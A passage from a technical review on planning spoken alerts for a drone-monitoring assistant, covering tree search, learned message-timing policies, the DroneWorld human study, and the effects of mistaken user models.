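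A forecast can still be good enough to justify a short message. Return to the case where the wind becomes critical at step 1, and suppose the assistant knows only that drone 3's battery might fail at step 2. It has two sensible options for Ruth over six steps:

- **Name drone 2 immediately, then report the battery if it fails.** This scores 9.20 if the battery fails and 6.00 if it doesn't.
- **Say "Wind speed", then look again at step 3.** If the battery has failed, report it in full, for a total of 9.92. If it hasn't, name drone 2 after all, for a total of 5.94.

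The short start gains 0.72 if the battery fails and loses 0.06 otherwise, so it is better whenever the probability of a battery failure is above about 8%. For Karl, it is never better.

The second option is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each possible situation. The published planner instead produces a fixed list of messages. If the list were "Wind speed" followed by the full battery alert, the assistant would report a battery fault even if none had occurred.

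### The cost of trying every sequence

To find the best plan, Das and colleagues had the planner list every allowed sequence over seven steps. The number depends on the vocabulary. Suppose it has 32 options: 24 full messages, six short ones that name only the type of problem, a beep and silence. If each option took one step, there would be 32⁷ sequences, about 34 billion. Planning is necessary because messages take more than one step, but this also greatly reduces the number of sequences to check. With full messages taking three steps and short ones taking two, only 20,768 sequences fit.

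The number of allowed sequences still grows by a factor of about 4.5 with each extra step, so a 14-step horizon would allow almost 800 million. For each one, the planner has to update the user's beliefs step by step. Das and colleagues gave each of their computing jobs at least 30 processor cores and 640 GB of memory, and each run stored every allowed sequence along with the predicted course of the user's beliefs. A drone console would have less hardware and less time. If it planned again after every click, it would have to finish within one step, which lasted 2.25 seconds in Das and colleagues' tests with people.

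A designer can start by discarding messages that are unlikely to help. If only four readings could become critical in the next seven steps, and the planner drops every message unrelated to them, about 4,000 sequences remain.

Uncertainty about the future undoes these savings. If each step could turn out in just two ways, seven steps would have 128 possible futures, and the best message at step 4 might differ between them. Das and colleagues suggest *Monte Carlo tree search* for this problem. It samples possible futures instead of listing them all:

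1. Start from the current readings and the current estimate of Ruth's beliefs.
2. Choose a message, simulate what happens next, and choose again, favouring messages that have done well in earlier simulations.
3. On reaching a point that the search hasn't explored, finish the scene with random messages.
4. Add the total reward to the running average of every message chosen along the way.
5. When time runs out, send the first message with the best average.

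The second step needs a rule for deciding when to try a message that has done less well so far. *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012) describes a common one, which picks the message with the highest value of:

average reward + 2*C* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, *n* is the number that tried this message, and *C* sets how strongly the search favours less-tried messages. Suppose that after 100 simulations, the full battery alert has averaged 8.5 over 80 attempts and "Wind speed" has averaged 8.1 over 20. With *C* = 1, their values are 8.98 and 9.06. The next simulation therefore tries "Wind speed" despite its lower average, because that average is less certain.

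*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that this kind of search avoids exploring every branch, can stop whenever its computing budget runs out, and needs only a simulator instead of a complete table of probabilities. Needing only a simulator matters most for the drones. The wind can drop in some simulations and the battery can fail early in others, so the averages account for both possibilities.

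However, the search may miss the best plan. "Wind speed" is a good opening for Ruth only if the battery alert follows soon. A simulation that picks messages at random would send that alert next about once in 32 tries, so the early averages would make the opening look worse than it is. Finishing each simulation with greedy choices would probably help, because a greedy assistant would report the battery at its first opportunity.

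*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a system for goal-oriented conversation that uses tree search in a similar way. Each point in its tree is a state of belief, and each branch is something the system could say. It plans with a lightweight model of the user and never calls the language model that plays the user in tests, which keeps the amount of computation steady as the search gets longer. Because the two models differ, the test is also harder than the 800 drone scenes, where the planner's assumptions about the user were always right.

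### Learning a policy for delayed reactions

Instead of searching during the task, an assistant can learn a policy beforehand and simply apply it. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2026), in *Timing the Message*, did this for tasks in which a person has to act within a second or two. Their assistant gives instructions such as "Slow down", so it has to predict when the person will move as well as what the person will know. It divides the response into three parts:

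- **Comprehension point:** the word at which the listener knows what to do.
- **Reaction delay:** the time between understanding and acting.
- **Follow-through:** how long the person keeps doing what the message asked before returning to their own judgement.

The researchers measured time in words, at about 0.3 seconds each. A driver who hears "Slow down for incoming traffic" understands the instruction after two words, or 0.6 seconds, and reacts two words later, so the car starts to slow after 1.2 seconds, before the message ends. "Avoid top-left danger zone, ascend" also has five words but puts the instruction last, so with the same delay the pilot can't respond until 2.1 seconds after the message starts. The drone planner can't represent this difference because in its model every message takes effect at its start.

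Delayed reactions also complicate the decision process. If the assistant said "Slow down" a moment ago and the car hasn't slowed yet, it can't tell from the car's position and speed alone whether to send another message. Hsu and colleagues therefore included a short history of recent situations and messages in the state, so that it contains what the assistant needs to predict the next state, as a Markov decision process requires.

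The policy is a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated people. At each moment it decides whether to speak, on what topic, how early the instruction should become clear and how long the message should be. The assistant then looks up a matching sentence in a prepared collection. It can also cut a message short or replace it if the situation changes, which the drone planner can't do. An earlier version of the work, *Timing the Message* (2025), gives the rewards for one task: +300 points for a safe landing, −300 for a crash and −1 for starting a message.

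The language model Llama 3 8B wrote the sentences and estimated how much a listener would understand after each word. The researchers therefore didn't have to collect hundreds of human judgements per sentence, but they haven't yet checked the estimates against real listeners.

They used three tasks, and in each one the assistant could see something that the person couldn't:

- **Piloting:** landing a spacecraft without entering danger zones that are invisible to the pilot.
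- **Driving:** passing three merging points on a highway, where the driver wrongly expects the other cars to give way.
- **Cooking:** preparing steak dinners in a shared kitchen, where the cook discovers that a workstation is occupied only on getting close to it.

For piloting and driving, they compared policies that made different assumptions about time:

| What the policy takes into account | Success in piloting | Success in driving |
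|---|---|---|
| No delay of any kind | 22% | 28% |
| Time needed to speak | 94% | 87% |
| Time needed to speak and reaction delay | 97% | 93% |

A fixed rule that warned pilots when they came close to danger never succeeded.

Most of the improvement came from accounting for speaking time. Adding the reaction delay raised success slightly more, but the gains over the middle row were not statistically significant (p = 0.16 and 0.14). With only five training runs per policy, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. For designers, these results favour modelling message length before reaction delay.

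The policies also failed when pilots reacted too slowly. Hsu and colleagues trained some of them on pilots whose reaction delays varied around two steps, then tested them on fixed delays from zero to four. These policies succeeded at least 96% of the time with delays of up to two steps but never with delays of three or four, even though roughly three in ten episodes in the more varied of the two training sets had a delay of three or more. Policies trained specifically for delays of three or four steps succeeded only 11% and 10% of the time. With delays this long, warnings in words may come too late. Three steps is about 0.9 seconds, and a tired or busy person could easily take that long to react.

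Longer messages appeared to help only where there was time for them. In piloting, the success rate was 97% whether the assistant was limited to bare commands or could also give longer instructions, which it chose only 1% of the time. In driving, it chose them 37% of the time, and the success rate rose from 93% to 97%, though this difference is within the spread between training runs.

A harder version of the piloting task left a narrower gap between two danger zones. The policy that ignored delays succeeded 2% of the time, the one that modelled speaking time 75%, and the one that also modelled reactions 83%. The 75% figure had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across training runs, so the difference between the last two policies is weak evidence that modelling reactions helped. The policy that modelled both began with short warnings to keep the pilot out of immediate danger, switched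 to longer messages once the descent had slowed, and stopped when the pilot could land unaided.

However, the researchers built the value of longer messages into the simulation. In the driving task, each extra word made the driver follow the instruction for two steps longer, and in the harder piloting task, each extra word earned extra reward. The experiments show that a policy can learn to trade detail against speed when the value of detail is known, but they can't show how much detail is worth to a person.

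In the cooking task, the researchers demonstrated a message that serves both purposes. When the assistant says "Go down, all stations occupied", the simulated cook starts moving after the first two words and uses the rest to plan what to do next. A drone assistant could order its words the same way, with "Land drone 3" first and the reason after.

### When each approach suits

Searching for a sequence of messages suits a task with a small vocabulary of messages, a horizon of a few steps and a usable forecast. The drone console mostly fits that description. The designer can see why the planner chose a plan, and can replace Ruth's starting beliefs with Karl's without retraining. The method also suits tasks where the aim is to keep someone informed, because it scores that person's beliefs directly.

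A learned policy makes more sense when the person has to act at a precise moment and the situation changes too fast for a search, because after training each decision takes one pass through a small network. But training needs a realistic simulator of both the task and the person, and the collapse at slightly longer delays shows how badly a policy can do outside the conditions it suits. The policies for piloting and driving worked without explicitly estimating what the person believed, because the simulated person never knew about the hidden danger. For the cooking task, Hsu and colleagues gave the policy an input showing whether the cook was aware of each object's state. On the drone console, where Ruth may already expect the wind, a policy would need a similar input, but the assistant would have to estimate it.

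The drone planner could use the timing model without becoming a learned policy. Its designer would delay each change in belief until the comprehension point, add a reaction delay before any expected click, and let the planner drop the rest of a message when something more urgent happens. With tree search and replanning after each response, this seems the most promising design for Ruth's console, though it would still depend on a good estimate of what she knows.

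## Testing the method with people

The planner's scores measure how well a sequence of messages works if operators respond as the planner assumes. Checking whether they do requires a test with real people.

### Why a simulated listener can't settle it

In the 800 simulated drone scenes, the planner's own equations also updated the simulated user's beliefs. The simulation could therefore show which parts of the planner raise the score, but not whether a high-scoring planner would help a real operator.

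The six-step plan for Ruth that opens with "Wind speed" and continues with the full battery alert scored 9.92, against 9.20 for naming the drone first. But if Ruth ignores incomplete messages because she assumes the system has glitched, her belief about the wind stays at 0.70 and the plan scores only 8.30, so naming the drone first would have been better. A test with a simulated listener that follows the planner's equations would miss this problem, because the plan would still score 9.92.

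People may well infer less from an AI assistant's message than from a person's. Das and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people drew fewer inferences from an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

Adding more varied simulated users helps only if they differ in how they respond. The users in the 800 scenes started with different knowledge, but all of them updated it by the same rule. In the appendix to the simulation paper, Das and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: later tests could use the forgetting rule they rejected for the planner to drive the simulated user. The planner's model would then not fully match the user. But the designers would still choose how the two differed, and real people aren't limited to those differences.

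### What to measure, and against what

A test has to measure both detection, which is the share of problems that the operator acts on in time, and false alarms. If it measured only detection, an operator who clicked on all 24 readings would get a perfect score. The test also has to measure separately how well people distinguish critical readings from safe ones and how readily they click on anything.

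Average catch time can mislead as a measure of speed because it leaves out problems the operator never catches. Suppose Karl uses one assistant and catches two easy problems in two seconds each but misses a hard one. With a second assistant, he catches the easy problems just as fast and the hard one after eight seconds. The second assistant is better, but his average catch time with it is four seconds instead of two. Researchers can avoid this by estimating, at each moment, how likely the operator is to catch a problem that is still open, counting a missed problem as open until the end of the scene.

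Experimenters need to measure the operator's beliefs both during and after the task. Questions after the task show what the operator retained, which matters for a handover or later review. Questions during the task show what the operator understood when it was time to act, but they interrupt the work and may draw attention to the readings they cover. Clicks are a less intrusive sign of what the operator believes at a given moment, though they don't show what the operator noticed but didn't act on.

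An assistant that leaves things out leaves some of the work to the listener. Participants might detect as much as before but find the job more tiring, so a test should include questions about mental demand and frustration.

To show that a user model helps, researchers need to compare the assistant with one that lacks the model but is otherwise just as capable. *Socratic* (2025) describes a randomised trial of an AI coach for teams in which the control group received no coaching. Such a trial can show whether the whole system is better than nothing, but not whether its model of the team is what helps. GOMA's small human study used a harder test, comparing its assistant with one that shared random facts.

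### The DroneWorld study

The main human test of the drone planner is the DroneWorld study by Das and colleagues. They preregistered it, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 120 people online and analysed data from 114, of whom 58 worked with the planner and 56 with a fixed-rule assistant.

Participants watched a grid of 24 numerical readings and clicked on any that became critical. The readings changed every 2.25 seconds for seven steps, so the live part of a scene lasted about 16 seconds. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding a message.

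Each person worked through 20 scenes containing 70 problems in total. Ten scenes came with a thorough briefing that covered about 75% of the problems to come, and ten with a thin one that covered about 30%. Their ratings before each scene showed that they remembered the briefing about nine times in ten.

Both assistants had seven steps of speaking time per scene. The fixed-rule assistant named problems in full in the order they began, and beeped if too little time remained for another full message. It gave two full messages per scene. Across the 20 scenes, the planner gave 28 full messages, 21 short ones and four beeps.

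| | Planner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after thin briefings | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after thorough briefings | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Late problems detected (starting at step 4 or 5) | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The overall difference in detection was significant (p = 0.003). After allowing for differences between people and scenes, the odds of catching a problem were 1.73 times as high with the planner (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5). The gap was 11.5 percentage points after thin briefings (p < 0.001) and a non-significant 3.3 points after thorough ones (p = 0.17).

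Participants with the planner were also better at telling critical readings from safe ones. They may have clicked on safe readings slightly more often, but the test for this increase in false alarms fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

The planner's users also responded faster, but again mainly after thin briefings, when their typical response came about 0.55 seconds sooner. After thorough briefings, the difference was 0.05 seconds and not significant.

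People mostly coped with the short messages. Their first click afterwards was on a fitting critical reading 92.7% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had clicked on at least one such reading after 95.3% of short messages, compared with 97.9% of full ones. Short messages saved 1.15 seconds of speech, but people took 0.62 seconds longer to reach a fitting reading once the message ended, presumably because they were still working out what it meant. Measured from the start of the message, they still reached one about half a second sooner than after full ones.

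The planner's helpfulness ratings stayed steady over the session, while those for the fixed rule declined. Participants reported no significant difference in mental demand or frustration. They agreed more strongly that the planner told them what they needed to know, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. One participant enjoyed working out the answers from the short messages, while another wrote, "I feel that only partly providing an answer slowed me down."

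Users' beliefs after the scene were not clearly better overall. Das and colleagues scored them by squared error, which averaged about 0.285. The error was 0.02 lower for the planner's users, with a confidence interval from 0.089 lower to 0.048 higher. Because that interval includes both a useful improvement and a modest loss, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the planner had no effect.

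The main predictions about detection and speed therefore held, but the one about more accurate beliefs did not. Das and colleagues had also predicted that a thorough briefing would help the planner's users more than the other group, but the opposite happened.

### Where the advantage came from

The planner and the fixed rule differed in which problems they mentioned, when they mentioned them and how much detail they gave. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the study supports the planner's policy as a whole and can't show that short messages caused the benefit.

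The published message schedules suggest that most of the difference between the two assistants came from which problems they chose to mention. In one scene with a thin briefing, drone 1's battery became critical at step 1, drone 2 entered a no-fly zone at step 2, and drone 2's distance became critical at step 3. The briefing had mentioned only the battery. The fixed-rule assistant spent its first three steps on the battery, then named the no-fly zone and ran out of time. The planner stayed silent for one step, then named the no-fly zone and the distance, both in full.

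The planner sent no short verbal messages in seven of the ten scenes with thin briefings. It sent 15 of its 21 short messages after thorough briefings, where its advantage was small and uncertain. So the clearest gain came mostly from scenes in which the planner sent complete messages about different problems.

A much simpler assistant might have done as well in those seven scenes. If it had skipped any problem covered in the briefing and named the rest in full, in the order they began, it could have named the same problems as the planner in all seven, depending on how it chose between problems that began together. The study therefore gives better support for leaving out problems the user already expects than for leaving out words when naming the others.

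The comparison assistant was also a weak baseline because it never prioritised. It gave no briefing or verbal message about 21 of the 70 problems, while the planner skipped two. About a quarter of its full messages named something the participant had already clicked on, compared with 6% of the planner's.

The large difference for late problems has the same cause. The fixed rule had always used up its speaking time on two earlier problems, so it never named a late one. The planner alerted people to five of the six late problems across all the scenes. The percentages come from hundreds of observations, but these all concern the same six problems, so a different set of scenes could give a different gap.

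The planner also had an advantage that a working system would lack, because the researchers gave it the contents of each briefing. Participants knew that the assistant had received the same briefing, so they had good reason to interpret a short message in light of it, but Ruth would have to guess what her assistant knows about her.

### How much the short messages relied on prior knowledge

The high success rate after short messages doesn't by itself show that people used what they knew. Someone who hears "Battery" can look at the four battery readings and click the low one without having heard a briefing. Das and colleagues compare the 92.7% success rate with 29.0% for a hypothetical listener who relies on the message alone, but that listener doesn't read the display.

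Prior knowledge did play some part. Participants had earlier rated whether they expected trouble with a reading as "no", "maybe" or "yes". Among the readings that fitted a message, each step up this scale raised the odds that a participant would click that reading first by 58%, even after the researchers accounted for the number on display. Participants probably combined their expectations with a quick search.

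The scoring was also generous. A short message counted as resolved if the participant clicked on any critical reading that fitted it. In one scene, the message "Battery" fitted both drone 3 and drone 4, but the briefing had mentioned only drone 3's failure. A click on drone 3 was enough, even if the participant never discovered the problem at drone 4.

Short messages look less effective when individual problems are counted. When only one critical reading fitted a short message, participants caught it 88.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% after a full message, so misses were about four times as common. When three critical readings fitted, participants caught each one 72.7% of the time. A short message can still be worthwhile in that case, because it leads to more than two detections on average. But an operator who must not miss a particular fault should hear its full name.

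The half-second gain in speed from short messages may be partly due to the problems they described. The planner tended to use short messages for problems that people expected and full ones for surprises, so the two kinds of message covered problems of different difficulty. Participants responded faster to the fixed-rule assistant's full messages than to the planner's, but this difference vanished once the researchers accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem.

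In an exploratory analysis, Das and colleagues also checked how well different models of the listener matched the planner's participants. A listener that used prior knowledge matched them better than a literal one (p = 0.01), but no better than one that did not update its beliefs (p = 0.52). The planner's model of how beliefs change therefore has little direct support, even though the messages it chose were useful.

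### Why the simulation pointed the other way

In the simulation, modelling the user's beliefs helped most when users started out well informed, whereas in DroneWorld the planner helped most when participants knew little. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict.

In the simulation, Das and colleagues compared two planners that both looked ahead, but only one had access to the user's actual beliefs. That access adds little when the user knows almost nothing, because a planner that assumes the user is ignorant is already nearly right.

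The human study compared the full planner with an assistant that followed a fixed rule and neither planned nor prioritised. After thin briefings, the fixed-rule assistant left 15 of 35 problems without a briefing or a verbal message, and the planner left two. After thorough briefings, the numbers were six and zero, so the fixed rule did worse when people knew less beforehand.

The scenes themselves may also explain some of the difference between the 11.5-point gap and the 3.3-point gap. Each scene always came with the same briefing, so the thin and thorough briefings went with different sets of problems. The overall comparison between assistants is still fair, because both groups saw every scene. Giving each scene a thin briefing for half the participants and a thorough one for the rest would separate the effect of the briefings from that of the scenes.

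### AI advisers in search-and-rescue teams

A larger effort to test assistants that reason about people was ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In its third study, teams of three ran search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared obstacles and a transporter moved victims (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025, *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*). Each team had two 17-minute missions, each including two minutes of planning, and scored points for rescues.

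The study had eight conditions. Six research groups each supplied an AI adviser, some teams had a human adviser, and others had none. In a short paper on the effectiveness of teamwork advice, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) describe the University of Southern California's adviser, which combined a POMDP with theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, analysed what 111 teams said during 222 missions. They sorted the missions into eight groups by topic of conversation, without using the scores. The groups' average scores still ranged from 421 to 635. They then divided each mission into tenths and tracked how a team's conversation moved between groups.

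Teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between groups in a significantly different pattern from teams with no adviser, but teams with a human adviser did not (p = 0.31). After advice from the Southern California system, 32.5% of teams' next steps were to a higher-scoring group and 20.0% to a lower-scoring one. The figures for the human adviser were 30.7% and 25.2%. With the other five AI advisers, teams moved down slightly more often than up.

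These results show that the advisers changed how teams talked, but not that they helped teams rescue more people. Unadvised teams did best on one measure, with 16 of their 28 missions falling into the three highest-scoring groups, compared with 9 of 28 for the Southern California adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised condition happened to get stronger teams. However, they inferred team strength from conversations held while the advisers were active, and the numbers would look the same if advice had disrupted those conversations. Measuring the teams' skill before any advice could distinguish these explanations.

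A more basic objection, from Gurney (2026) in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, is that teams could do well on the ASIST tasks without much social interaction, so an adviser's ability to reason about minds had little to contribute. Gurney adds that the advisers were still valuable, so an adviser can succeed in such a test for reasons unrelated to its model of people.

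There is some evidence against the objection. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues found that teams with greater social perceptiveness tended to score higher, so social skill may have helped the players. But even if it did, they didn't necessarily need an adviser that understood them.

Researchers can check a task for this weakness before they recruit anyone. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes scales for rating how much team members depend on each other. These range from people working separately, so that the team's result is the sum of their efforts, to everyone having to exchange information and solve problems together. For a drone assistant, researchers can check more directly by testing whether the best messages differ between users. If the same sequence of messages is best for both Ruth and Karl, no model of either one can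 improve it.

### A test that would isolate the user model

To find out what the user model contributes, researchers could keep the planner, its vocabulary and its speaking time the same, and change only what it assumes about the participant:

- **Correct model:** the planner receives the briefing that this participant heard.
- **Generic model:** the planner assumes that every participant is equally likely to know about each problem.
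- **Wrong model:** the planner receives a briefing that a different participant heard.

Each scene would need two briefings, and half the participants would hear each one. The messages planned for one half would serve as the wrong-model messages for the other. Both halves would hear the same two sequences, so if one sequence were better for everyone, its advantage couldn't be mistaken for a benefit of modelling the user.

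The six-step drone example shows what the planner's own equations predict:

| | Participant briefed like Ruth | Participant briefed like Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Messages planned for Ruth | 9.92 | 7.40 |
| Messages planned for Karl | 9.20 | 9.20 |

According to the model, matching the messages to the listener raises the score by 0.72 for people like Ruth and by 1.80 for people like Karl. Unlike the simulation, this test could prove the model wrong. If people briefed like Ruth ignored short messages, their score with the messages planned for Ruth would drop to 8.30, and they would score higher with the messages planned for Karl.

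Comparing results for the correct and generic models would measure the benefit of knowing the user, and comparing the generic and wrong models would measure the harm of being mistaken. A fourth group could have the correct model but receive only full messages, which would separate the effect of choosing which problem to mention from the effect of choosing how to word it. A fifth could use the simple rule that skips whatever the briefing covered. If that rule matched the full planner, a designer could save a great deal of computation.

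Researchers should measure clicks and false alarms throughout. They could also question participants about some problems right after a click and again at the end of the scene, as Das and colleagues propose, to see whether beliefs fade.

The test would need many participants, because all the assistants except the simple rule would be good planners. If the user model accounts for a third of the advantage found in DroneWorld, measured in log-odds, comparing two models with separate groups would take about nine times as many people to give an equally clear result, or roughly 1,000. Having each person try every model would reduce that number, but a few misleading messages might make people distrust the good ones that follow. A sensible compromise would be to have each person try the correct and generic models, and a separate group try the wrong one.

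If the correct model proved useful, the next version of the test should add a group whose planner starts with the generic model and updates it from the operator's clicks, glances and replies. This group's results would show how much of the benefit remains when the assistant has to infer what the operator knows.

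## Mistaken user models and misleading messages

Unlike the planner in DroneWorld, a working assistant has to infer what its user knows, and it will sometimes be wrong. Underrating Ruth's knowledge wastes a few seconds, but overrating it may leave her without a detail she needed.

### Overrating what the user knows

Return to the six-step example, in which the assistant mentions the wind at drone 2 first and then gives a full message about drone 3's battery. It can shorten the wind message to "Wind speed" or name the drone. For a user like Ruth, who expected the wind fault, the short version raises the total reward from 9.20 to 9.92, a gain of 0.72. For a user like Karl, who didn't expect it, the short version lowers the total to 7.40, a loss of 1.80. If *p* is the probability that the user expected the fault, shortening the message pays only when:

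0.72*p* > 1.80(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 1.80 / 2.52, or about 0.71. At even odds, the short message loses 0.54 on average.

Ruth's gain and Karl's loss come from the same trade-off. Each user hears about the battery one step sooner, which is worth 0.90, but has a less accurate belief about the wind for all six steps, by 0.03 per step for Ruth and 0.45 per step for Karl.

A threshold of 0.71 is too low if missing the wind fault could destroy a drone. The reward counts late news about the battery and ignorance about the wind in the same units. But a battery warning that arrives one step late, or 2.25 seconds in DroneWorld, will seldom cost a drone. An operator who never finds the wind fault may well lose one. A designer can allow for this by giving beliefs about the wind more weight than beliefs about the battery:

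| Weight of the wind fault | Gain if the user expected it | Loss if not | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the battery | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.71 |
| Twice the battery | 0.54 | 4.50 | 0.89 |
| Three times the battery | 0.36 | 7.20 | 0.95 |
| Five times the battery | 0.00 | 12.60 | Never worthwhile |

At five times the weight, even Ruth gains nothing from the short message, because her small remaining doubt about the wind cancels the benefit of the earlier battery warning. If the battery fault is instead twice as serious as the wind fault, the threshold falls to about 0.36.

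When the assistant overestimates what a user knows, the usual sign is that short messages fail where full ones succeed. The user asks "Which drone?", clicks on the wrong drone, or does nothing. The assistant should then name the drone and lower its estimate of what this user knows.

### Errors that confirm themselves

Those signs appear only if the assistant speaks. Suppose Ruth has forgotten about the battery, but the assistant gives a probability of 0.99 to her knowing about it, because her briefing covered it, and therefore says nothing. The only evidence left is that she doesn't click. With the likelihoods used earlier (0.2 for a missing click from an informed operator and 0.9 from an uninformed one), the estimate falls to 0.96 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.52 after three. If the assistant attributes her inaction to a radio call, the estimate may not fall at all. If the estimate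 starts at exactly 1, no evidence can lower it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the alternative by its prior probability, which is zero.

The error can also persist after the incident. If drone 3 happens to land before its battery runs out, the log will record a fault that caused no harm even though the assistant stayed silent. An assistant that learns from its logs may count this as a success and stay silent more often. Such an error is *self-confirming* because it leads the assistant to act in ways that keep evidence against the error from appearing.

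An assistant that underrates its user may also never correct the mistake. If it assumes Karl can't interpret a beep, it never beeps, so it never learns that he can. It spends extra time speaking as a result, but is unlikely to lose a drone.

One remedy is to keep the estimates less certain. If the designer caps the probability that Ruth knows at 0.95, that probability drops below one half after two missing clicks, whereas without the cap it is still above one half after three. The assistant can also gradually return its estimate to the average for all operators when it has no recent evidence about her.

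Occasional checks can expose errors that a cap doesn't fix. In a quiet moment, the assistant could ask "Any battery trouble?" without naming the drone. Suppose it assumes that Ruth knows of 90% of the faults it leaves out, when she knows of only 60%. Ten checks would typically turn up four faults she didn't know about. If the assumption were right, four or more would turn up only about 1.3% of the time. Some checks need to be random, because an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain never tests its confident estimates.

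Full wording is also the safer default, so the assistant should shorten a message only when it has evidence for doing so. How much evidence it needs is still an open question. Das and colleagues propose a study that separately varies the accuracy of the assistant's estimate of what the user knows and its confidence in that estimate, to find out when users can still recover from an incomplete message. The distinction matters because an inaccurate estimate does much less damage if the assistant treats it as a guess.

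### When more data does not help

Some errors come from *noise*, the random variation in a small sample. Suppose Karl correctly interprets half of all beeps. An estimate of this rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points after 20 beeps, and by about one point after 2,000.

Now suppose he interprets 80% of beeps when he is free and 20% when he is on the radio, and spends half his time in each state. A model with a single rate will settle on 50% with ever greater precision, but every prediction will be wrong by 30 percentage points. This is *misspecification*, in which the model leaves out something that matters, so more data can't correct it. The resulting errors follow a pattern. If the assistant's predictions are too high during radio calls and too low at other times, the designer needs to add radio calls to the model.

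Most research on the effects of wrong human models concerns people's goals rather than their knowledge, but the inference works the same way, by reasoning backwards from actions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a human model must be for the goals inferred from it to be accurate. They first considered tasks where a person can choose from a continuous range of actions. They proved that, for any record of actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have goals that the system would get badly wrong.

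To construct this person, they placed the deviations at precisely the actions in the record, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further assumption, they proved that the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2 / *c*) × average divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets, and *c* reflects how sharply the person's behaviour distinguishes possible goals. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The assumption roughly excludes erratic preferences, such as those of a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. But in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a landing game, small errors in the model didn't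 produce large errors in the inferred goals.

Larger errors in the form of the model are more serious. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), the harm from assuming the wrong type of person was much greater than any effect of the person's irrationality. One simulated person could plan only a few steps ahead and walked to the only reward within that range. A system that assumed the person planned further ahead inferred that this reward must be nearly as good as a distant one, which the person had never considered. A drone assistant could make the same mistake if Ruth works on drone 4 because she hasn't seen drone 3's battery reading. It may infer that she considers the battery unimportant and stop mentioning it.

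*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. A shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits may buy the one in flashy packaging, and a robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot moves its estimate towards the opposite of what the person wants. But some wrong assumptions did less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure can err in the safer direction. For drone alerts, that usually means assuming the user doesn't know.

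A wrong user model can also make an assistant's help worse than no help. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot helps a simulated person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. The researchers trained robots to help people with one learning strategy and tested them on people with others. Robots that assumed the person already knew the best option were worse than no help in almost every case. Robots that assumed the person was learning generally did better, even when they assumed the wrong strategy. However, only robots with the correct model could help people who used the common strategy of picking the option with the best rewards so far but occasionally trying another at random.

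The user's model of the assistant can be wrong too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the effect of help into two parts:

actual benefit = benefit if the person used the information perfectly − penalty for misusing it

A person may do worse with the assistant's help than alone. Better information doesn't guarantee a better result, because people may also misuse it more. If Karl takes "Wind speed" to mean drone 3 and diverts it without checking, the assistant's message has made matters worse even though it was true.

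*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that starts with an accurate estimate of how much weight a person gives to each fact. The estimate becomes inaccurate as the person learns from experience. The analysis also implies that misjudging a novice's weight distorts the algorithm's estimate of the person's error more than misjudging an expert's weight by the same amount. Suppose the right weight for some fact is 1. A novice who gives it 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If the algorithm puts the novice's weight at 0.4, it calculates a squared error of 0.36, which is 0.11 too high. An expert who gives the fact 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01. If the algorithm puts the expert's weight at 0.8, it calculates 0.04, which is 0.03 too high.

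People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models users who consider how their feedback will affect the system. In its preliminary results, different user behaviours led to drastically different performance. For instance, Ruth might discover that a click stops the voice and start clicking to silence it. An assistant that takes every click as a sign of understanding would then increasingly overestimate her understanding.

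A designer doesn't have to get every part of the model right. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) tested a simple user model on simulated people who were more complicated than it assumed. Accurately measuring a person's progress towards their goal mattered more than capturing everything that might make them give up. When the form of the model is roughly right, a few interactions can improve it. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant advised a simulated user on planning a day trip. The user accepted much more of its advice over the first five interactions, as the assistant's estimate of the user's preferences improved.

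### Listeners who expect less from a machine

The drone planner's user model assumes that people will work out what a short message means, but they may try less hard when the message comes from a machine. In *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), 40 people played a game in which they guessed which of three objects a message referred to. The researchers told them that ChatGPT had written the messages and could use only the words "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle".

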